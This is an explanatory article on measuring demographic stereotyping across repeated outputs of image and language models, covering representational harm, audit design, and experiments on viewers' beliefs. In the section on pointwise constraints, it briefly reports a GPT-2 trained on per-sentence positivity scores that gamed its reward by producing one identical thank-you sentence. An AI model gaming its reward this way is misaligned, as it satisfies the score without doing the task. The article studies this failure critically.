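# Measuring demographic stereotyping across repeated outputs of text and image models

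## What it means for a set of outputs to stereotype

A generative model produces text or images in response to a written prompt. Someone who repeatedly asks a model for a photo of an engineer, or a story about a nurse, may get nearly the same kind of person each time, with the same gender, skin colour and approximate age. The set as a whole stereotypes even though each output is unobjectionable by itself. Researchers look for this with audits, in which they send a fixed set of prompts to a model many times and analyse the outputs.

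*Beyond the Prompt* (Vandewiele, Synave and colleagues, 2025) audited six image generators that anyone can download and run. Each was prompted 100 times, in the same words, for a photorealistic portrait of a surgeon. Four of the models (HunyuanImage 2.1, HiDream-I1-dev, Qwen-Image and Stable Diffusion XL) returned 100 men. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large returned 98 men and two women, and FLUX.1-dev returned 17 men and 83 women. When the prompt said "nurse" instead of "surgeon", all six models returned 100 women. Men work as nurses all over the world, so the 600 portraits together stereotype nurses, even though any one of them would be unobjectionable.

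The prompt in this case was neutral, meaning it named a role without mentioning gender, race, age or any other group membership. Any pattern in the outputs therefore came from the models.

### Outputs as draws from a distribution

The same prompt gives different results because models generate outputs partly at random. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), draws one, and repeats. Most image generators start from random noise and refine it step by step into a picture, so new noise gives a new picture. In both cases, the model and its settings determine the probability of every possible output for a given prompt, and each request draws one output according to those probabilities.

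An audit measures that distribution, or just the probability p(g | x) that an output for prompt x depicts a member of group g. If k out of n outputs depict a member of the group, k/n is an estimate of p(g | x). For women in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large's images of surgeons, the estimate is 2/100.

The gender split in a set of outputs is only an estimate of the model's underlying rate. A model that depicts a surgeon as a woman 3% of the time would still produce an all-male set of 100 about once in twenty tries (0.97^100 ≈ 0.05), so such a set does not prove that the model never depicts female surgeons. It does rule out anything close to an even split, since a model with an even split would produce 100 men in a row with a probability of 1 in 2^100.

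Post-training also shapes the distribution, so it isn't simply a copy of the training data. Post-training comes after the first large training run and makes a model follow instructions and the developer's policies. According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), it can flatten a language model's distributions until the model portrays groups one-dimensionally, which does the most harm to groups that people have long portrayed that way.

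### Representational harm

The usual argument that a lopsided distribution can be harmful even if nobody loses anything by it starts from the distinction between allocational and representational harm. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (Katzman, Wang and colleagues, 2023) credits this distinction to Barocas, Crawford, Shapiro and Wallach (2017). A system does allocational harm when it denies members of a group a job, a loan or a service. Representational harm comes from how a system portrays a social group, or from its leaving the group out. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (Rauh, Mellor and colleagues, 2022), a DeepMind paper on designing tests for language models, adds that representational harm often contributes to allocational harm but can do damage in its own right. It can also reach people who never use the system.

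Katzman and colleagues wrote about image tagging, in which software attaches words to photographs, and they distinguished four types of representational harm:

- Reifying treats social groups as natural and fixed, as when software sorts faces into exactly two genders.
- Stereotyping spreads over-generalised beliefs that keep a social hierarchy in place. Their example is a system that tags female doctors as nurses.
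- Demeaning casts a group as less worthy of respect. A system does this if it tags a religious group's wedding clothes as a "costume".
- Erasing fails to recognise a group or the things bound up with it, as when a system does not apply the tag "person" to people in hijabs.

Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2023) reviewed 172 articles and frameworks for *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* and extended these types from tagging to algorithmic systems in general. In their account, stereotyping often takes the form of repeated over- and under-representation, and erasure is the extreme case. This account fits generated images well, since the nurse portraits stereotype women and, according to Vandewiele and colleagues, also erase the men who do the job.

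A lopsided count is not always a stereotype. Katzman and colleagues define the harm as damage to a group's standing in society, so the pattern must match a belief that ranks or confines the group. The 83 female surgeons from FLUX.1-dev are hard to interpret that way, since there is no familiar belief that surgery is women's work. The same model produced 80 women among 100 hospital directors and 96 among 100 paramedics, though only 10 among 100 cardiologists. This looks more like a general tendency to depict women than a stereotype about surgeons.

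Auditors therefore have to infer harm from a count. *Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning* (2022) describes types of harm such as stereotyping as theoretical constructs, which researchers can measure only indirectly, through things they can observe. Katzman and colleagues advise auditors to state which type of harm they are measuring, because the same kind of count can be used for any of the four types.

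### Instance harm and distributional harm

A second distinction, independent of the first, is between instance harms and distributional harms. Rauh and colleagues define an instance harm as a single output or interaction that is harmful by itself, such as a slur. A distributional harm comes from outputs that are harmful in aggregate, and an observer can detect it only over many independent outputs. In their example, the sentence "he was a doctor" is fine by itself. But if a model refers to doctors as male more often than as any other gender when the context leaves gender open, the pattern could be a distributional harm.

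A set of outputs can stereotype even if every sentence in it about a male doctor is faultless, so the harm is not the sum of many small harms. This makes the remedy different from the one for slurs. A developer can aim for fewer slurs, and ideally none, but a model that never wrote "he was a doctor" would be as lopsided as one that always did. Rauh and colleagues note that measures of distributional harm are therefore usually comparisons between groups.

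The same distinction appears in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), the paper that introduced DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow. A chatbot that obeys a rule against stereotypes will not write that women make bad scientists, but it may still rarely mention women when users ask about notable scientists. Katzman and colleagues similarly describe image tagging systems that tend to give men tags about professions and women tags about appearance. Such a system portrays men and women differently even if every tag is correct.

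Distributional harm was already receiving attention in 2022. Of the 17 tests for language models that Rauh and colleagues classified, 13 addressed it and four addressed instance harm. Neutral prompts were less common. *Laissez-Faire Harms* (Shieh, Vassel and colleagues, 2024) observes that the most widely used methods wrote the identity into the prompt, as in "The Black woman works as a ...". Such a prompt can show what a model associates with Black women, but not how often Black women appear in its outputs when the prompt doesn't specify an identity.

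### Who appears, and how the model describes them

A model can do well on one of these questions and badly on the other. *Gender bias in text-to-image generative artificial intelligence* (Weinmann, Messingschlager and Appel, 2026) examined both in DALL·E 3, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion XL, using a different set of images for each question.

To find out who appears, researchers asked image models for a "color portrait photograph of a person" and got 141 women and 51 men. Replacing "person" with "competent person" produced 45 women and 147 men, and none of Stable Diffusion's 64 images showed a woman. To find out how the models portray each gender, the researchers generated 384 portraits of "a man" and 384 of "a woman" and measured the faces. The women's heads tilted further to the side, by an average of 7.7 degrees compared with 5.6 for the men. The women's smiles were also stronger on the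 two platforms that produced smiling portraits. Psychologists associate both cues with low dominance. Stable Diffusion thus gave women the more deferential pose even though 56 of its 64 "person" portraits showed women, but its gap in head tilt was small.

Weinmann and colleagues use "representational bias" for bias in who appears and "presentational bias" for bias in how they are portrayed. Representational harm is the broader term and covers both. Their design also handles cases where a neutral prompt yields no women, so the auditor has to ask for women explicitly to study how they are portrayed.

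The same two questions apply to stories. Sojib, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Despite her age, Margaret was eager to make a change*, had three language models write 594 stories of about 500 words on everyday matters such as online banking and making friends. When the prompt asked for a story for "a person", the main character's median age was 30, and only 6% of main characters were between 40 and 59. (Another language model estimated most of these ages, since only 24% of the stories gave one, but the median was also 30 in the stories that did.) When the prompt asked for a story for an older adult, someone younger helped the main character in about 55% of cases and someone of the same age in 8%. The evidence that older characters were also less able to solve their own problems is weaker: 46% did so, compared with 57% of younger ones, and the difference could be due to chance. Sojib and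 colleagues are concerned that 30-year-old characters recur across the stories, and do not regard any single story about one as biased.

The two questions are harder to separate for roles. Shieh and colleagues sort harms into omission, subordination and stereotyping. Omission concerns who appears. To study subordination, they used prompts in which one character has power over another, such as a doctor treating a patient in need, and counted which groups the models put in each position. These are counts of people, but they also capture description, since a character's role is part of how the model portrays them.

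A set of outputs can include demographic groups in more even numbers and still portray them differently. *Neutrality Bites* (Finkley, Li and Walsh, 2026) cites work by Mickel and colleagues in which models produced more women than before but still described women and men differently.

### From image search to generators

In 2015, before these models existed, Kay, Matuszek and Munson used this method to compare the numbers of men and women in image search results for occupations. An image generator makes a new picture for each request instead of selecting from existing ones as a search engine does, so an auditor has to generate the pictures before counting them.

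Lucy and Bamman conducted an early audit of text generators, studying stories by OpenAI's model GPT-3. According to Finkley and colleagues' summary, the stories described feminine characters mainly by their appearance and associated masculine ones with power. Realistic image generators reached the public in 2022, and audits followed that same year, including one by Bianchi and colleagues. *Smiling Women Pitching Down* (2023) compared 15,300 images from DALL-E 2, an average of 100 for each of 153 occupations, with census labour statistics and Google Images. DALL-E 2 showed too few women in male-dominated fields and too many in female-dominated ones. It also showed more women than men with smiles and lowered heads. Both patterns were stronger in DALL-E 2's images than in Google Images.

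Audits have since grown larger. Shieh and colleagues collected 500,000 texts, with 1,000 responses to each of 100 prompts from each of five language models. Audits have also moved beyond jobs. Most of the work on gender reviewed in the *Survey of Bias In Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) was about occupations, but a year later Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, used 3,217 neutral prompts about activities, objects and everyday settings, with 200 images per prompt from each of five models. They kept about 2.3 million images after discarding those with no person or with people of different genders. By September 2026 there were enough models for *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) to compare successive generations of image generators, using 2,000 images per model.

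### The steps of a measurement

Whoever runs an audit has five decisions to make, in this order.

1. Prompts. The auditor chooses the wording and the number of outputs to draw. When Vandewiele and colleagues tried the bare words "a surgeon" they often got a group scene, so they asked for "a portrait of a surgeon". Small additions can matter a great deal: FLUX.1-dev gave 67 men in 100 for a "corporate" portrait of a surgeon and five for a "beautiful" one.

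2. Settings. Language models have a temperature, which makes the choice of each next token more or less random. Image generators have a guidance scale, which controls how strongly the picture has to match the prompt. Companies that offer a model only through their own service may conceal such settings, change them, or add hidden instructions to the prompt, which is why Vandewiele and colleagues kept to models that they could run themselves.

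3. Labels. Someone, or some program, has to decide whom each output depicts. For images the *Survey of Bias In Text-to-Image Generation* restricts this to perceived gender, since a synthetic person has no identity to report. For their 23,800 stories about talking animals Finkley and colleagues went by pronouns, and found 2.2% feminine characters, 40.6% masculine ones and no gendered pronoun in the rest. The feminine share is thus about 2% of all stories but about 5% of those that assign a gender, and the auditor has to say which of the two is meant.

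4. Reference. Shares mean little until the auditor compares them with a reference distribution, such as equal shares or workforce statistics. The difference between the two is the skew. Against equal shares, a model with no female surgeons is 50 percentage points short of women and FLUX.1-dev, with 83, has 33 too many, so the all-male model does worse. Vandewiele and colleagues also cite a figure of 17% for women among surgeons in the United Kingdom. Against that, the all-male model is 17 points short and FLUX.1-dev is 66 points over, and the order reverses. Workforce figures vary by country, too: *The Digital Mirror* (2025) grouped occupations by the share of women in Finland, and cautions that some would fall into another group elsewhere.

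5. Score. Finally the auditor condenses the skews for many prompts into one or a few numbers, and a careless formula can make the stereotype vanish. Qwen-Image gave 100 male surgeons and 100 female nurses. Pooled, that is 100 men and 100 women, a perfect balance.

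## Why reviewing outputs one at a time misses the harm

Checking a model's outputs one at a time and rejecting the bad ones works for slurs, but it misses the stereotype in a set of engineers who are nearly all men. A more careful reviewer would miss it too, because the pattern is only visible across the set.

### What a pass rate records

Suppose a reviewer, either a person or a program, sees one picture of an engineer at a time and passes or rejects it. There is nothing wrong with a picture of a male engineer or a picture of a female engineer, so the reviewer passes both. A set of a hundred pictures therefore gets a pass rate of 100% whether it shows all men, all women, or any mix of the two.

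Reviewers also reject pictures for unrelated faults, such as a hand with six fingers, but this changes little. Let m be the share of men in the set, a the rate at which the reviewer passes pictures of men, and b the rate for pictures of women. The pass rate for the whole set is

m·a + (1 − m)·b

If the reviewer treats men and women alike, a equals b and m drops out of the formula, so the pass rate is the same whatever the share of men.

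A reviewer could be stricter with pictures of men, hoping to get more pictures of women. The pass rate would then fall in a straight line as m rises, so it would be highest at m = 0. A developer who trained the model to raise that pass rate would push it towards producing a hundred pictures of women. No values of a and b make an even split, or any other mixture, score better than both extremes.

Human raters may well favour images that match occupational stereotypes. In *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations*, Kay, Matuszek and Munson (2015) asked people to pick the best picture for an occupation and to rate whole pages of search results. People preferred pictures of men for male-dominated occupations and pictures of women for female-dominated ones, even after the researchers allowed for other differences between the pictures. If people who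 rate generated images share this preference, a model trained on their ratings of single images would drift towards showing only men as engineers.

An audit avoids the problem because its score belongs to the set, not to any picture in it.

### Pointwise and distributional constraints

Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020) express this difference mathematically in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*. In their example, a developer wants every text from a language model to be about sports, and half of the texts to mention a female character. They represent each requirement with a feature φ(x), which is 1 if text x has the property and 0 if not, and a target for the average of φ over all the texts the model generates.

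The target for sports is 1, meaning every text must be about sports. Khalifa and colleagues call this a pointwise constraint, and a reviewer can check it one text at a time. The target for female characters is 0.5, meaning half the texts must feature one. This is a distributional constraint, because no single text can meet or break it. Most methods for controlling a language model reward each output separately, and according to Khalifa and colleagues, such methods cannot enforce a distributional constraint.

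Their experiments include an extreme case of what scoring outputs one at a time can overlook. They compared several methods of training GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to write "very positive" sentences. One method rewarded each sentence for being positive and for being likely under the original model. When the researchers drew 10,000 sentences from the model trained this way, all of them were the same thank-you to readers for supporting journalism, which received the full score for positivity.

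Khalifa and colleagues' own method looks for the distribution that meets the targets while departing as little as possible from the original model. If a(x) is the original probability of text x, the solution has the form

p(x) ∝ a(x)·e^(λφ(x))

where λ is a number chosen to hit the target. With one yes-or-no feature this is simple arithmetic. A version of GPT-2 trained on Wikipedia biographies wrote about women 7.4% of the time. To reach 50%, every biography of a woman has to become about 6.8 times as likely (0.5/0.074), and every biography of a man about 0.54 times as likely (0.5/0.926). The method does not forbid or rewrite any biography. All of the correction is in the odds.

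Training a model to follow the new odds was harder than calculating them. The share of women rose to about 36%, well short of the target. When the researchers also required every biography to be about a scientist, 75% of the biographies were about scientists and 29% were about women. So a developer can state a distributional goal exactly and still miss it, and would only find out by counting across many outputs.

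### What one user sees

Users are in much the same position as the reviewer. Suppose that a service returns four pictures per request, and that its model depicts engineers as men 76% of the time. The chance that all four pictures show men is 0.76^4, or 33%. With equal shares it would be 0.5^4, or 6%. The full range of grids looks like this:

| Men in a grid of four | Model with 76% men | Model with 50% men |
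|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33% | 6% |
| 3 | 42% | 25% |
| 2 | 20% | 38% |
| 1 | 4% | 25% |
| 0 | 0.3% | 6% |

The skewed model is thus about five times as likely to produce an all-male grid, but seeing one is only weak evidence of skew. The even-handed model produces an all-male grid for one user in sixteen, and two thirds of the skewed model's grids contain at least one woman. A user who asks for an engineer only once or twice cannot tell the two models apart.

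If a thousand users each request one grid of four pictures, the skewed model produces about 3,040 men in 4,000 pictures, and the even model produces about 2,000. Chance could not explain a gap that large, but nobody can see the pattern unless someone pools the grids. Each user sees only four pictures, and a reviewer who judged all 4,000 one at a time would pass them.

Missing groups are even harder to detect in small grids. A group with a true share of 10% is absent from 66% of grids of four, so its absence from one grid is weak evidence that the model leaves it out. It is absent from only 0.5% of sets of fifty.

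For *I don't see myself represented here at all*, Ghosh, Lutz and Caliskan (2024) interviewed 14 users of Stable Diffusion and showed each of them two sets of 50 portraits, for prompts that matched the user's own nationality, gender or both. A British woman had expected "somewhat of a split" between men and women for a person from the UK, but saw mostly men. A Canadian man of Asian descent found nobody he identified with in either of his sets. A man from urban India accepted that most of the people shown would be rural, but had hoped that one or two pictures would look like him. These complaints are about the sets as a whole, so none of the interviewees could have made them after seeing a single picture.

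Even fifty pictures can be too few to show whether a model underrepresents a small group. One interviewee belonged to an Indigenous community in Bangladesh and didn't see it in the pictures. "We're small but we're there," she said. If a model depicted groups in exact proportion to the population, a group that makes up 1% of it would still be missing from about 61% of sets of fifty. Her disappointment is evidence of how it feels to be absent, but much weaker evidence of how often the model depicts her community.

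The same researchers had 133 other people choose 20 of 50 pictures of "a person" and rank them by how well they matched expectations. The picture that people most often placed in the top two rows ranked 40th of 50 in similarity to the rest of the set. So the output that best matches people's expectations can be a poor guide to what the model usually produces.

Some people also miss a skew that is in front of them. *Representativeness and face-ism*, an article on gender bias in image search, cites evidence that people with sexist attitudes are less likely to recognise gender-biased results.

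### The objection that skew is not yet harm

Interviewees who looked for people like themselves in the outputs and found none were clearly upset. The more common worry about skewed sets of outputs is that people who see mostly male engineers will come to think of engineering as men's work, but counting outputs cannot show whether this happens.

In *Beyond Behaviorist Representational Harms*, Chien and Danks (2024) raise this objection to most existing definitions of representational harm. They argue that a skewed set shows an association between a group and a role, and that researchers have left the step from association to cause implicit. People reason about what they see and compare it with their own experience, so they may see a pattern without accepting it. Some associations may also be permissible. Their example is a system that depicts less-educated people as less creditworthy, which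 could describe the economy correctly and help someone design better policy.

Chien and Danks define representational harm as a change in someone's beliefs, attention, feelings or other mental states that could leave a person worse off. By this definition, a hundred images of male surgeons would cause no harm if nobody saw them. To find harm, researchers would have to study people, for instance with the questionnaires psychologists already use to measure social anxiety or regret over decisions.

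Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025) argue in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* that an output can cause harm without changing anyone's beliefs. They separate what a system does from the effects of doing it, drawing on the philosopher J. L. Austin, who treated utterances as actions. "Can you pass the salt?" is a request, and the arrival of the salt is its effect. Similarly, stereotyping, demeaning and erasing are things a system does with language, and the harm is the effect of making a harmful social hierarchy more firmly established. Corvi and colleagues class all of Chien and Danks's harms as effects. But they also hold that an output which reproduces such a hierarchy entrenches it as soon as it is generated, and that influence on people's beliefs is a further effect, which may come then or later.

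An auditor's job differs under the two positions. Outputs are direct evidence of harm if entrenchment happens when the model generates them and the auditor can show that they reproduce a hierarchy. If harm is instead a change in how people think, outputs are only evidence of a risk.

Corvi and colleagues' taxonomy is also limited by single-output review. It lists dozens of patterns for annotators to look for in one utterance at a time, such as calling all members of a group alike or denying that a group exists. The researchers acknowledge that this approach records occurrences and not distributions, and that extending it would mean looking at propositions instead of utterances. An annotator would find nothing to mark in any of a thousand sentences about male doctors, though together they arguably convey the proposition that doctors are men.

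### Experiments with image search

The earliest relevant experiments on whether skewed sets change people's beliefs used search results. Kay and colleagues asked people in the United States what percentage of workers in various occupations were women, hiding this question among others about education, growth and prestige. Two weeks later, the same people saw an artificial page of search results, in which the researchers had set the share of women, and immediately answered the question again.

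The second answer depended mostly on the first, with a coefficient of 0.80. The page's share of women had a coefficient of 0.070 (standard error 0.024), so replacing a page of all men with a page of all women would raise the average estimate by about seven percentage points, the largest change a page could make. Going from 50% women to the 24% in the example above would lower the estimate by about 1.8 points.

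The effect is real but small, likely because participants already knew a good deal about these jobs. Before they saw any pictures, their estimates accounted for about 72% of the variation in the actual shares.

Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022), in *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, controlled for that knowledge by choosing jobs that few Americans have heard of: chandler, draper, peruker and lapidary. In one experiment, 130 people said whether a man or a woman was more likely to do each job, saw a page of search results, and answered again. For some jobs the page showed 90% men, and for others it was evenly split. The researchers took these ratios from Google results for the word "person" in different countries.

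Afterwards, participants named a woman 58% of the time for jobs with balanced pages and 31% of the time for jobs with male-dominated pages. They also chose the female applicant more often in a mock hiring decision if the page had been balanced. The difference between 58% and 31% is much larger than the one Kay and colleagues found, although a choice between two options and an estimated percentage are not directly comparable.

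Participants in the experiment assumed from the start that these workers were men, and the male-dominated pages did not significantly change that assumption (P = 0.32). The balanced pages produced the change. Vlasceanu and Amodio think the male-dominated pages kept the assumption in place by reinforcing it, but the result is equally compatible with those pages having had no effect.

Their next experiment, with 137 people, is better evidence that a skewed set can influence people's answers. It compared pages of 90% men with pages of 70% women, and both shifted answers in the expected direction. The shift towards women was about three times as large, perhaps because the male-dominated pages matched what people already believed. A further experiment with 128 people found the same pattern and extended it to hiring choices. All of these measurements were taken immediately after a single exposure,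 and no one's job depended on the answers.

In a preregistered experiment reported in *Online images amplify gender bias*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024) asked 423 Americans to rate how strongly they associated each of 22 occupations with women or men, on a scale from −1 to 1. Before each rating, one group looked up the occupation on Google Images, another used Google News to find a written description of it, and a control group searched for something unrelated, such as apples or guitars.

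The image group's associations were on average 0.06 stronger than those of either other group. Reading descriptions made no detectable difference compared with searching for guitars. The difference was much larger for some jobs. For example, people who read about models rated the job −0.32 (negative ratings lean towards women), and people who looked at pictures of models rated it −0.62.

Guilbeault and colleagues also gave participants a timed sorting test of how readily they link men with science and women with the liberal arts. The image group scored higher than the control group, but its lead over the text group could have been chance (P = 0.09), and the researchers call these results only suggestive. The experiment compared pictures with text, not skewed pictures with balanced ones, so it cannot isolate the effect of the skew. People who uploaded a gendered picture reported stronger associations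 than people who uploaded a gendered text about the same job, which suggests that pictures have an influence of their own.

### Experiments with generated images and text

Only some of the research uses the output of generative models. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) asked Stable Diffusion for headshots of a financial manager, and 85% of the pictures showed white men. In the United States, men of all races make up 44.3% of financial managers.

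The experiment had 100 participants. In each of 100 rounds, they looked at six faces, one man and one woman from each of three groups: white, Asian and Black. They picked the person they thought was most likely to be a financial manager. One group then saw generated images of financial managers, three at a time for 1.5 seconds, while a control group saw abstract fractal patterns. Everyone then repeated the task.

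In the first group, white men rose from 32.4% to 38.2% of choices, while in the control group they fell from 28.4% to 27.3%. The difference between these changes was statistically significant (P = 0.02), and a follow-up experiment replicated the finding. This experiment fits the question of this section most closely because its pictures came from a widely used generator and kept that generator's skew. However, no group saw a balanced set of generated managers, so it is hard to tell how much of the rise came from the proportions and how much from seeing pictures of managers at all.

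*Stereotypes in Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content* (Gao, Xia and Zhong, 2025) reports five preregistered experiments with 2,994 American adults on how the supply of stereotypical AI images affects which images people select. Participants made fewer biased choices when they were offered fewer stereotypical images. Awareness of the problem was not enough to stop them from choosing stereotypes that seemed harmless. A skewed set of images can therefore spread without changing anyone's beliefs, because users pick from what the model gives them.

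For text, the evidence is more about how models describe people than whom they depict. For *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (2025), Allan, Azcona and colleagues ran four experiments with 782 people, using character descriptions by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 with controlled gender stereotypes. They point out that the fear of AI amplifying people's existing bias had rested on plausible assumptions, and that no one had demonstrated the effect against a baseline. They conclude from their results that generative AI will amplify bias without robust safeguards, but can remove or even reverse it with them.

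*Humanlike AI Can Strengthen Women's Belief in Sexist Stereotypes* reports experiments on chatbots that state stereotypes outright, a harm that a reviewer could catch in a single output. A claim about gender and mathematics strengthened belief in the stereotype among some women, but not among liberal women or conservative men. This result is little evidence about the effects of skewed sets of outputs, except that an average effect may hide groups who do not respond at all.

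### Small effects and many viewers

Most of these experiments measured people minutes after one session. Guilbeault and colleagues repeated their sorting test three days later, and only the image group still scored significantly higher than the control group. Glickman and Sharot say they do not know how long their effect lasts. Kay and colleagues cite cultivation theory, an idea from television research that repeated exposure gradually shapes beliefs about the world, but their experiment did not test it. None of the experiments followed people through months of ordinary use, in which they might see four pictures or one story at a time, about many different jobs.

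The effects may therefore fade, or everyday experience may outweigh them, but they could also accumulate. Even then, the change in each person may be tiny, and Chien and Danks warn against dismissing it for that reason. A slight drop in one person's likelihood of applying for a job may not call for any remedy, but the same drop across a whole group could change who applies and who gets hired.

People are unlikely to report such an influence. In another of Glickman and Sharot's experiments, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were going to the right, alongside algorithms of different quality. One algorithm overstated the percentage by about 25 points on average, and participants' estimates rose by about two points. An accurate algorithm improved their estimates by a similar amount. When asked afterwards, participants said the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than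 the biased one.

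## Choosing prompts and the number of outputs

An auditor has to decide what to ask a model and how many times to ask it. Mistakes in either decision are easy to miss. A prompt can unintentionally hint at a gender, and a hundred outputs can provide no more information than about thirty.

### Cues in prompts that look neutral

The wording of a neutral prompt can still push the outputs towards one group. *Exposing Blindspots* (2025), a study of cultural bias in image generators, includes a smaller test of gender and skin tone in 12 occupations. The researchers started from "A photograph of a person" plus the occupation and had a language model write ten paraphrases, which they describe as strictly gender-neutral. They then generated ten images per occupation with each of five image models.

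One of the occupations was "model". Its paraphrases include a model in "a high-fashion outfit", a close-up of a model with "minimalist makeup" and a model "showcasing jewelry". None of them mentions a woman, but photographs of makeup and jewellery mostly show women, so an image generator might produce women because of those details and not because of the job. The pictures of models were heavily skewed towards women. Much of that skew probably comes from the occupation itself, but it is impossible to tell how much because the researchers did not report results for the bare prompt.

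Vandewiele and colleagues made such a comparison in their study of hospital portraits. They prompted six image models for portraits of people in five roles, with either no adjective before "portrait" or one of "neutral", "aesthetic", "corporate" and "beautiful". They generated 100 images for every combination, a total of 15,000, and labelled them by hand. The table gives the number of men in some of these sets of 100.

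| Model and role | No adjective | "neutral" | "aesthetic" | "corporate" | "beautiful" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev, surgeon | 17 | 17 | 7 | 67 | 5 |
| FLUX.1-dev, cardiologist | 90 | 79 | 58 | 96 | 43 |
| HiDream-I1-dev, hospital director | 72 | 46 | 57 | 25 | 15 |
| Stable Diffusion XL, paramedic | 82 | 70 | 69 | 72 | 20 |
| Qwen-Image, surgeon | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

"Beautiful" had the most consistent effect. Compared with no adjective, it lowered the number of men in 18 of 24 pairs of model and role and never raised it. These pairs exclude nurses, who were women in every image.

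The evidence that "corporate" reinforces male depictions, as Vandewiele and colleagues conclude, is weaker than their abstract suggests. Compared with no adjective, the word raised the number of men in only seven pairs and lowered it in ten. Most of the large rises came from FLUX.1-dev. In HiDream-I1-dev, "corporate" reduced the number of male hospital directors from 72 to 25, and even "neutral" reduced it to 46. An auditor therefore can't predict from a word's connotations how it will affect a particular model's outputs.

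Every prompt in the study included "ultra realistic photography, 4K, HDR", because five of 100 trial images generated without such wording were not photorealistic. These words could themselves influence how people are depicted, but the study cannot show whether they do because it had no comparison set without them.

Plitsis, Bouritsas and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search*, built a program to test how far an innocent-looking phrase can shift the result. A language model writes a prompt one token at a time, under instructions not to reveal gender. At each step, a classifier uses the image model's internal activity to estimate how likely each candidate prompt is to produce, say, a man. The search keeps candidates that score high and still read as natural English.

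Most of the experiments used Stable Diffusion 1.5, an old model. It depicted 58% of artists as men, but 79% when the prompt included "focusing intently". When the prompt included "ethereally beautiful", it depicted 84% of artists as women. Adding "with intense focus" to "scientist" raised the share of men from 65% to 95%.

These are worst cases because the program was searching for them, and few people would call "ethereally beautiful" neutral. One of the printed examples even includes a gendered pronoun, describing a doctor as committed to "her patient's well-being". A more useful finding is that a model can look balanced on the usual prompts but not on others. A version of the model that other researchers had retrained to balance its outputs produced 49% men on a list of occupation prompts written by people, but 76% on prompts from the search.

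### Short templates and longer scenes

Keeping prompts short is an obvious precaution against cues in the wording. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works. For each of 300 stereotypes, the researchers took a neutral prompt that described a scene and had a language model write a second scene and a bare template, "a photo of" the subject. Another language model checked each text for cues and found none in 98% of the templates, 75% of the second scenes and 37% of the original scenes.

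Templates are cleaner, but they are a poor guide to how a model draws the same subject in a scene. For the 246 subjects that can be drawn alone, Dai and colleagues measured how strongly the scene and template images leaned towards the stereotype. The squared difference between the two measurements averaged 0.198, about twice the 0.095 that came from shuffling the labels. Cues explain part of the gap, since scenes with a cue for the stereotype leaned further towards it. But among the 86 subjects whose original scene had no cue, the squared difference still averaged 0.167, compared with 0.097 for shuffled labels.

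An auditor who wants to describe what users get needs both template prompts and prompts that describe scenes, and should report the results separately. The template isolates the association with the word "engineer", and the scenes show whether that association persists when the engineer is inspecting a bridge or eating lunch.

Detail can also reduce bias. *MineTheGap* (2025), which describes a method for finding prompts that expose bias, argues that a more specific prompt leaves less room for interpretation and so for bias. Plitsis and colleagues say that more detailed prompts make the problem worse. Both can be right, because the effect depends on what the detail specifies. A prompt that specifies the person's appearance leaves the model little to fill in, while "focusing intently" leaves gender open but makes one gender more likely. *MineTheGap* compares 15 images from one prompt with 15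 images from reworded versions of it. Any auditor can do the same, with little extra work, to check whether a result depends on one phrasing.

Someone should also check the prompts one at a time before the audit starts, because a faint cue to a group is easy to overlook beside a blatant one. When Dai and colleagues gave four language models a neutral prompt alongside two versions that named a group, the models identified the neutral one in 78% to 99% of cases. When given each prompt alone, they classified only 74% to 89% of the neutral prompts as neutral.

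### Forced choices and stories

With a language model, the auditor can also choose how much freedom to give it. In a forced choice, the model picks between fixed options, such as "his" or "her" in a sentence about an engineer's lunch. Two widely used stereotype datasets, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, similarly pair a stereotypical sentence with an anti-stereotypical one and test which the model prefers. An open task, such as writing a short story about an engineer, leaves the choice of character to the model.

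Forced choices are easy to run, and the auditor doesn't have to work out afterwards whom the answer depicts. But recording only the preferred answer hides how strongly the model prefers it. If one model gives "his" a probability of 55% and another gives it 95%, they get the same score, although stories that followed these probabilities would use "his" at very different rates. The auditor can avoid this by recording the probabilities, if the developer makes them available, or by sampling the answer many times.

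The answer options also affect the results. To label their images, Dai and colleagues asked a vision model to choose which of two attributes each image showed, with the attributes in random order and "neither" as a third option. One of their two labelling models, GPT-5.4, answered "neither" for 60% of the images from neutral prompts. Without that option, it would have had to assign those images to one of the two attributes. Similarly, a language model that must choose between "his" and "her" has to give the engineer a gender, even if it would otherwise have used no pronoun.

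A direct question also reveals what is being tested. Post-training may have trained a model to answer that an engineer can be anyone, but the same model may still write story after story about a man. A story request gives no such hint and is closer to what people use these models for. The drawbacks are that stories are longer, they need labels, and many leave gender open, as more than half of Finkley and colleagues' animal stories did.

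Forced-choice and story prompts measure different things, so a result from one should not replace a result from the other. Forced choices suit a quick comparison across hundreds of occupations, but claims about who appears in a model's stories should be based on stories it has generated.

### A fresh session for each request

Audit calculations usually treat each output as an independent draw from the same distribution. Repeated requests within one chat don't meet this assumption, because the earlier conversation is part of the model's input. If the model's first engineer was a man called David, its second answer may repeat David or may choose someone different because David has already appeared. A later section covers what happens when people repeat a question within one conversation.

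A model that generates pictures within a conversation may edit an earlier picture instead of making a new one, according to OpenAI's developer documentation, *Image generation*. Twenty requests for an engineer might yield twenty versions of the same man. Developers can force a new picture with a setting, but the earlier exchange stays in the conversation, so starting a new session for each request is safer.

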